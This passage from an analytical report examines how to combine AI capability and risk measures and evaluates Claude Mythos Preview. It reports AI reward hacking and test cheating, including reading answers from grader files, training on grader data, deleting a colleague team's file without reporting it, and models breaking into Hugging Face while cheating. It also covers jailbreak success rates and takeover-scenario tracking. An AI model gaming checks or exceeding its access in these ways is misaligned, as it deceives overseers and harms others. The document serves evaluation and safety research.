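A weighted sum converts every measure into one unit and adds them up. Rises and falls in risk both add to the score, because it measures how much an advance matters, not whether it is welcome. Suppose 0.01 points of risk count as much as one index point. P then scores 10 + 1 = 11, Q scores 3 + 30 = 33 and R scores 6 + 10 = 16, so the order is Q, R, P. If one index point is instead worth 0.1 points of risk, P scores 10.1, R scores 7 and Q scores 6. Changing only the weight moves Q from first to last.

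This method assumes that an index point is worth the same anywhere on the scale, which is doubtful. It also assumes that enough capability can outweigh any amount of risk. At the second rate, a gain of 13 index points with no effect on risk counts for more than an advance that adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

The change in expected loss is the change in the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, P adds 1,000 expected deaths, Q adds 30,000 and R prevents 10,000. Including the benefits of capability requires expressing them in lives too. Suppose each index point leads to medical advances that save 500 people. The expected net effect is then that P saves 4,000 lives, R saves 13,000 and Q causes 28,500 deaths.

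Unlike the weighted sum above, this calculation distinguishes beneficial advances from harmful ones. But it needs far more evidence, including a risk estimate accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point. Experts' estimates of AI's effect on a single kind of ransomware attack have differed tenfold. If Q's true effect on risk were a tenth of the estimate, it would cause a net loss of 1,500 lives and matter least of the three.

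A gate sets a limit for each measure, and an advance counts as significant if it passes any one of them. With limits of 15 index points and 0.2 points of risk, only Q passes. A gate needs no exchange rate or equal steps, because only which side of the limit a result falls on matters. Someone still has to choose the limits, and if the index limit were 8 points, P would pass too. An advance that narrowly missed both limits, gaining 14 index points and adding 0.19 points of risk, would fail. Each extra measure also adds another chance of a false alarm.

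The last option is a dashboard, which shows the measures side by side without a total. It can rank two advances only when one is ahead on every measure. Here P has the largest capability gain, Q has the largest effect on risk and R is second on both, so the dashboard leaves all three unranked. This avoids implying an order that the measures don't support. But it relies on readers to weigh the measures in their heads, and two readers may reach opposite conclusions without finding out where they differ.

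### Who sets the exchange rate

No experiment could show how many index points are worth 0.01 points of risk. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how many patients a better model would help and how many people a catastrophe would kill. But two people could agree on these facts and still choose different rates, because one cares more about patients who are ill now and the other about future generations. They may also disagree about whether it is fair that a developer's customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model while people who never use it share the risk.

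Standardising the measures, which means dividing each by its typical size among past advances, doesn't remove the value judgement. It makes that judgement depend on which advances happened to come before. Suppose the typical advance gains 5 index points and changes the risk by 0.05 points. Standardising then makes 0.01 points of risk equal to one index point, which puts Q first. If the past advances had included some very dangerous ones, so that the typical change in risk was 0.5 points, the rate would be 0.1 and Q would come last. This is perverse, because a given danger counts for less the more dangerous past releases were.

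People who rank countries have had these arguments for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes several ways to set weights in indices of things like competitiveness or sustainable development. Experts can divide a fixed number of points among the measures, or researchers can survey the public. In conjoint analysis, people choose between options with different levels of each measure, and researchers infer the weights from their choices. Researchers can also calculate weights from correlations in the data, without relying on anyone's opinion, but those correlations don't show how much each measure matters.

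Some statisticians, whom the OECD handbook calls non-aggregators, would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider any weights arbitrary. Aggregators reply that a single figure can capture something real and gets policymakers' attention. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute. It says an index is justified by its fitness for a particular purpose and its acceptance by peers, and it asks builders to test how far the result depends on their choices by varying the weights, the measures included, the method of putting them on a common scale and the rule for combining them.

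For P, Q and R, the test of the weights takes a few lines of algebra.

| Risk change that counts as one index point | Order |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.023 percentage points | Q, R, P |
| 0.023 to 0.041 | Q, P, R |
| 0.041 to 0.067 | P, Q, R |
| Above 0.067 | P, R, Q |

R never comes first. People who disagree about the rate can still agree on the winner. If one person chose 0.001 and another 0.03, a thirtyfold difference, both would rank Q first. They need to resolve the disagreement only if their rates fall on opposite sides of 0.041.

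### Counting twice, hiding failures and chasing points

Correlated measures can distort a total even when every weight looks fair. For example, an index might give equal weight to three coding tests and one test of safeguards against misuse. If a new model gains 8 points on each coding test and loses 12 on safeguards, the index rises by 3. But if the coding tests all measure much the same skill and we count them as one, the index falls by 2. The handbook recommends deciding whether a correlation is an overlap to correct or a real feature of the subject.

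Double counting can also happen when capability and risk measures are combined. Many risk estimates start from a benchmark score, so adding index points to a risk estimate may count one gain in hacking skill twice. This is a mistake if both numbers are meant to measure danger, but it is harmless if the index points measure benefits and the risk estimate measures harms.

A composite score can "disguise serious failings in some dimensions", as the OECD handbook puts it, because a good score on one test can compensate for a bad score on another. On the Artificial Analysis index, for example, a model that scores 20 points lower on avoiding invented answers can make up the whole loss by scoring 10 points higher on the test of command-line work.

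Multiplying the scores limits how much a high score can compensate for a low one. A model that scores 90 for usefulness and 10 for safeguards has the same average as one that scores 50 on both. But its geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30, compared with 50 for the balanced model. Multiplying requires scales with a true zero, which rules out the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A gate allows no compensation, which is a good reason to use one where a single failure could be disastrous.

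Developers who know the rule will also respond to it. Under a weighted sum, they can work on whichever component is easiest to improve. Under a gate, they have a reason to aim for a score just below the limit, or to choose test conditions that produce one. A dashboard has no total to raise, but a company can still advertise only the measure that makes it look good.

### Why propensity has to be in the set

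The measures so far leave out how a model tends to behave. For harms that a model causes on its own initiative, a rough formula is

chance of harm = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

A capability index bears only on the second factor.

The leading models are close in capability. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the top four scored between 50 and 53. In November, Artificial Analysis placed Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found it about level with Fable 5.2 as a coding agent. But these models cheat at quite different rates, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026.

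One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan runs each model repeatedly through 25 such scenarios.

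| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table could easily be due to chance. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so that model may cheat about as often as Neon. The tenfold gap between Astra and Neon is harder to explain by chance, and the gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 can't be due to chance.

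Capability and propensity can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 but cheated less than a third as often. If cheating in these scenarios were a fair proxy for more serious misbehaviour, which nobody has shown, Opus 5.5 would have to be about 3.4 times as likely as Opus 5 to succeed when it tried to be equally dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute attributes cheating largely to training techniques and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

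Models don't have a single propensity for safety, either. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but they cheated more than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging the results of the two tests would hide both findings.

Another reason to measure cheating is that it distorts capability scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at tasks from a hacking benchmark. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they had, for example, searched the internet for published solutions or read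 the answer from the testing system's files. Strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

A risk model that uses pass rates that include cheated passes as its key risk indicator will overstate hacking skill. But discarding the cheated passes loses information, because an agent that breaks into the testing system has shown both some skill and a willingness to use it where it shouldn't. It is better to report honest solves and cheating separately.

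Propensities are hard to measure well. People and AI judges both miss cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits them. The program reliably detects use of the planted loopholes, but it can't count cheats that nobody foresaw.

The setting matters even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A low cheating rate in tests of single agents is therefore weak evidence that the same agents will rarely cheat in teams.

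Low rates can also mislead because they describe a single attempt, when what matters is how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. In Gray Swan's tests of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, a single attempt broke through Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Neon's 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. The true figures are probably lower, since a model may refuse some requests every time, which means attempts are not really independent.

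Gray Swan publishes results for nine risk areas and keeps the test questions private. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them.

### Dashboards that already exist

Most studies that cover several dangers have not combined them into a total. For instance, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separately assesses cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

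A more ambitious attempt is TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards AI taking control from humans. Otto (2026) announced it in January in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, on behalf of the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful models. The site takes nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper, such as long-horizon planning and weapons acquisition, and matches them to public benchmarks. It then links the capabilities to four takeover scenarios. It lists only AI development for a takeover by self-improvement. For a takeover by AI systems that hold powerful positions and collude, it lists planning, political strategy and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

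Jamie Harris, a reader, asked what the percentages on the main graph measured, and whether a benchmark heading for 100% within a year meant a takeover within a year. Otto answered that they are mostly the share of questions a model gets right, and that 100% does not mean a takeover, because nobody knows what level of capability would allow one. He added that almost all of the 15 people in a quick survey could say what the site was tracking. This is only partly reassuring, because someone can know that a site tracks dangerous capabilities and still misread its graph.

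Thomas Kwa of METR questioned the site's scale for time horizons, which set 100% at eight hours. He wrote that METR's own working lower bound for a takeover was 40 hours, though he then called that figure more of an initial guess at a warning level. Within a week, the site had changed the 100% mark to 40 hours. This would have lowered the score of a model with a 4.9-hour horizon, like Claude Opus 4.5, from 61% to 12%. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which is roughly 100% on the new scale, and no takeover had occurred.

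Another reader asked why Claude models held most of the records. One of the site's contributors replied that Anthropic publishes more results. The virology test, for example, had a score for Claude Opus 4.5 but none for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can therefore look less dangerous by publishing fewer results. The OECD handbook's remedy is to estimate missing values and state how reliable each estimate is. TakeOverBench does show how many months have passed since each benchmark's last update.

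The sharpest objection, in comments on another copy of *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, was that reckless developers would train their models to do well on these tests. The reply was that companies mostly pursue profitable skills, which don't include helping to make bioweapons, and that they already train for the profitable tests, such as METR's. It added that the site only collects existing benchmarks, which developers could train on anyway. This is a fair answer to the worry about inflated scores. But a developer may prefer a low score, or no score, on a test of danger. The reply doesn't address this incentive, which is stronger for such tests than the incentive to inflate scores.

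The same questions of presentation arise for broader dashboards. Globaïa's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* shows capability scores alongside recorded incidents, market data and people's estimates of p(doom). Its capability chart used the Artificial Analysis index until November 2026, when Globaïa switched to the ECI because the index's new version covered only recent models and could no longer show a trend from 2023.

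A dashboard without a total score isn't necessarily neutral. A note on Globaïa's chart correctly says that the scale is arbitrary, but the summary below it says AI capability is accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Points on an AI index can't support a comparison with electricity or the steam engine.

### Choosing and checking a set

No rule suits every purpose, so it makes sense to start with the decision to be made. Suppose a government agency has to decide, whenever a much stronger model comes out, whether to tighten checks on people who order synthetic DNA. It worries that novices might make a pathogen with the model's help.

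The agency needs only enough measures to cover the premises that link a higher score to that danger. Scores on a private set of laboratory questions, reported with error bars, would show whether the gain is real and concerns the right skill. A laboratory trial with beginners would show whether the skill carries over to real work, and its result, the share who succeed, is easy to interpret. The rate at which persistent attackers get past the safeguards would show whether novices could get the model's help. How many people would try remains a matter of judgement. The agency doesn't need a general capability index, because no premise here depends on one. A company deciding whether to let agents run its servers unsupervised would want a different set of measures, and the rate at which the agents cheat would be among the most important.

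Next, before it sees any results, the agency should write down which ones would change its decision. It might promise to tighten the checks if the model doubles beginners' success rate and a determined attacker can get past the safeguards in more than half of attempts. This is stricter than a gate because both conditions have to hold. Requiring both makes sense here because good advice does little harm if nobody can extract it. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the agency could drop the second condition, because users could then remove the safeguards.

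Writing the rule down early also lets the agency check whether its measures are good enough to apply it. The 2025 laboratory trial, for example, would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If the agency can't afford a trial that large, it should choose an easier task with a higher success rate or accept more uncertainty, and say so.

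The agency can then backtest the rule by applying it to past models as if they were new. A rule based only on test questions would have tightened the checks in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists. A rule that also required a clear result in the laboratory would not have tightened them, because the trial that summer found no significant difference. We can't be sure which rule would have been right. A backtest can show how often a rule would have raised an alarm and how much warning it would have given, but not whether it predicts catastrophes, because there haven't been any. There are few past models to test on, so an agency that tries twenty rules will probably find one that fits by luck. It should choose the rule using the older models and check it on the newer ones.

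The next step is to vary the weights and limits, as with P, Q and R. If the decision is the same whether the agency requires success rates to rise by half or to double, the agency can stop arguing about the limit. If the decision changes, the agency should spend most of its remaining effort on the limit and publish the range of limits over which its decision holds.

Finally, the agency should replace the laboratory questions once they saturate. Running both the old and new tests on one generation of models would keep the record continuous. But a test on which every model does well is sometimes worth keeping. If all the leading models cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, the cheating test would no longer rank them, but a new model that cheated in 10% would stand out. The agency should retire a measure only when it can no longer give a warning. It should set the conditions for doing so in advance,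 so that nobody can drop a test because its latest result was unwelcome.

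## Claude Mythos Preview judged by each measure

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. With eight months of later evidence, we can check the early judgements about the model against each of the six premises that lead from a score to a catastrophe.

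### A real gain, but in what?

Luck can't explain the improvement. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of tasks, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 67%. Even if we treat the two scores as independent, the gap is about ten standard errors. Outside testers also found large gains on private tests, which are less likely to have leaked. Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, although the network had no active defenders.

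The model cheated on some of Anthropic's tests of AI research, in two ways the company hadn't seen in those tests before. In one case, it trained a forecasting program on the data the grader would use. Anthropic excluded such runs from the final scores and had people check the best remaining runs.

An attacker has to find a weakness and then turn it into a working attack, and it is less clear which of these skills the model had improved at. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test the ability to turn weaknesses into working attacks. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after the announcement, was about three months ahead of the trend.

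Every public benchmark for finding weaknesses was saturated, and reports from users were mixed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's main improvements were raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

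Some people argued at the time that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. They were often looking at scores from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at nearly saturated benchmarks. On Cybench, for example, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used, every time it tried.

### How far above the line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and compared both with the trend line through the earlier leading models on the AECI, the company's capability index. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, which is within the usual error.

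The apparent speed-up depends heavily on where the bend in the trend line is placed. With the bend at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. But the later line in the second calculation is fitted to only two models, released two months apart, so a two-point error in either score would change the later pace by about 12 points a year.

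Errors of that size are plausible. Anthropic noted that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its score precisely. The company was least certain about which benchmarks to include, because a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight.

Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders placed the model roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. A reader pointed out that this placement was not independent, because the outsiders had only converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale. The difference between this result and Anthropic's may come mostly from the comparison group. Anthropic had been behind other developers on the public index, so the same score could be a large jump for the company and ordinary progress for the field.

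The time horizon was even less useful. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours from the model's capability scores, while Todd expected about 40. In May, METR estimated that an early version had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval fell entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. The same month, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had also found that most reasonable changes to its formula would shorten recent 50% horizons.

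Todd had named the 80% horizon as a key result to watch and expected it to be about six hours. *Claude Mythos Preview surpasses evaluation limits, showing rapid AI progress* reports three hours, still more than double Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. METR tested the early version, which may explain some of the shortfall.

### Three explanations for the jump

One possible explanation for the jump is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. A developer can't repeat such an increase every few months, so if size was the cause, there would be a single jump followed by a return to something like the old pace. Todd thought this or a fluke was the most likely explanation.

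**AI-assisted research.** If AI had sped up the work that produced Mythos Preview, each new model should help build the next, and later models should rise further and further above the old trend line. Anthropic rejected this explanation. The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that they had not had significant help from AI. Several early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview also turned out to be exaggerated. In any case, the model could not have contributed to the progress that led to it, so the jump was not evidence of how much it would speed up later work.

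In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Todd doubted the survey and preferred an estimate of 1.6 times, which he thought would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

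The interviews are the most direct evidence against AI-assisted research, but Anthropic acknowledged that they are the evidence it can least support in public, because the details of the advances are sensitive.

Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and multi-step tasks than Epoch AI's index, and Mythos Preview was especially good at those, which would explain its jump on the AECI. If so, the jump should be smaller on an index with a different mix of tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this properly without the company's private benchmarks. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index also shows a jump, but hacking is so similar to coding that this hardly counts against the explanation.

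Opus 4.7's return to the old line fits the first explanation, since Opus models are smaller than Mythos models. It is only weak evidence about the second, because Mythos Preview had been in internal use only since 24 February and had little time to help with Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test of the second explanation. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than the early Mythos Preview. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, so progress had apparently not continued at four times the old pace.

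But progress didn't return to the old pace either. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The most plausible reading seems to be dprkay's, that capabilities jumped once and then grew moderately faster, partly because Anthropic used the model internally. A larger model could have caused most of the jump in April even if AI-assisted research caused much of the later speed-up.

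### Effects outside the tests

Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing the model. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Epoch AI tracks how many serious flaws 21 major software and hardware organisations disclose. Before the announcement, the most they had disclosed in a month was about 490. They disclosed around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also shows an increase across all reporting organisations, from 2,926 high- and critical-severity flaws published in March to 7,995 in November, about 2.7 times as many.

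We can't tell from these numbers how much of the increase came from a better model. Organisations were also spending far more on the search, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. The total had also more than doubled between the previous November and March, before Mythos Preview was announced, though some partners were already using it. A fairer test would be to give an older model the same budget and code, and count how many of the flaws it found.

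Disclosure lets developers repair flaws that were already in the software, so more disclosures don't mean more danger, either. The danger comes from attackers who find the same flaws before developers do, or who exploit them before users install the repair.

The programme's participants gave more direct evidence that the model's skill carries over to real work. According to Epoch AI, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare said the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Palo Alto Networks also said that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. But these are the companies' own accounts, and the claim about testing doesn't separate Mythos Preview's results from those of its rivals.

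### What it did to the risk

In April, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from its models remained low. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It thought the risk from new kinds of weapon would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone, but it was much less certain of this. In one trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical flaws.

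Anthropic also rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, but the model's skill made its rare misbehavior more worrying. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done such a check before.

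Anthropic was least sure about automated research. The model had saturated its task-based tests, so the company relied mostly on its experience of using the model. In that use, the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. In a survey of 18 staff members, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

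Anthropic held the model back because it feared that wide access would speed up cyberattacks before defenders had repaired their software. None of these judgements explains the decision, and the company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. That policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of cyberattacks could cost billions without coming close to either.

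The benefit of waiting depended on how soon attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about four months of progress behind Mythos Preview at hacking, so the delay could give defenders only a short head start. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

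The last premise, that the change in risk is large enough to alter a decision, was clearly true for Anthropic. But the company never published an estimate of how much a general release would have increased the risk, and the available cyber risk models could not have produced a reliable one.

No published forecast of the probability of catastrophe is known to have changed because of Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made its 2026 forecasts in May and June, after the announcement, but those alone don't show what its members would have predicted in March. The closest thing to a revision is a conditional one about the speed of progress. Redwood Research's post on the productivity survey says that a real fourfold gain would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, but doubts that the gain was real.

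### Which measures would have misled

| Measure | Result in spring 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 100% | Harder tests put the model well ahead of GPT-5.5 |
| AECI, bend at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times the old pace | METR's November estimate was 1.9 times |
| AECI, bend at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times the old pace | Mythos 5 was roughly on trend |
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours | METR needed longer tasks to measure such models |
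| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Not crossed | Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold |
| Published forecasts of catastrophe | No known change | No known change |

The ratio of 4.28 would have misled a reader most about the pace of progress. Someone who extended that line would have expected about 45 more AECI points by early December, compared with about 19 at the pace METR later estimated. The lower ratio was close to METR's estimate, but METR also used the AECI, so the agreement doesn't show that the index is sound.

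Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed a risk threshold, yet Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. A reader who checked only the thresholds would therefore have underestimated the danger. Epoch AI's general index would have been little better as a guide, because hardly any of its benchmarks concern cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity index came closest to measuring what worried Anthropic, but Epoch AI published it in June, partly using benchmarks that didn't exist when the model was announced. In April, the best evidence was Anthropic's own trials on real software. In one, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do so reliably in a simplified version of the browser with some defences removed.
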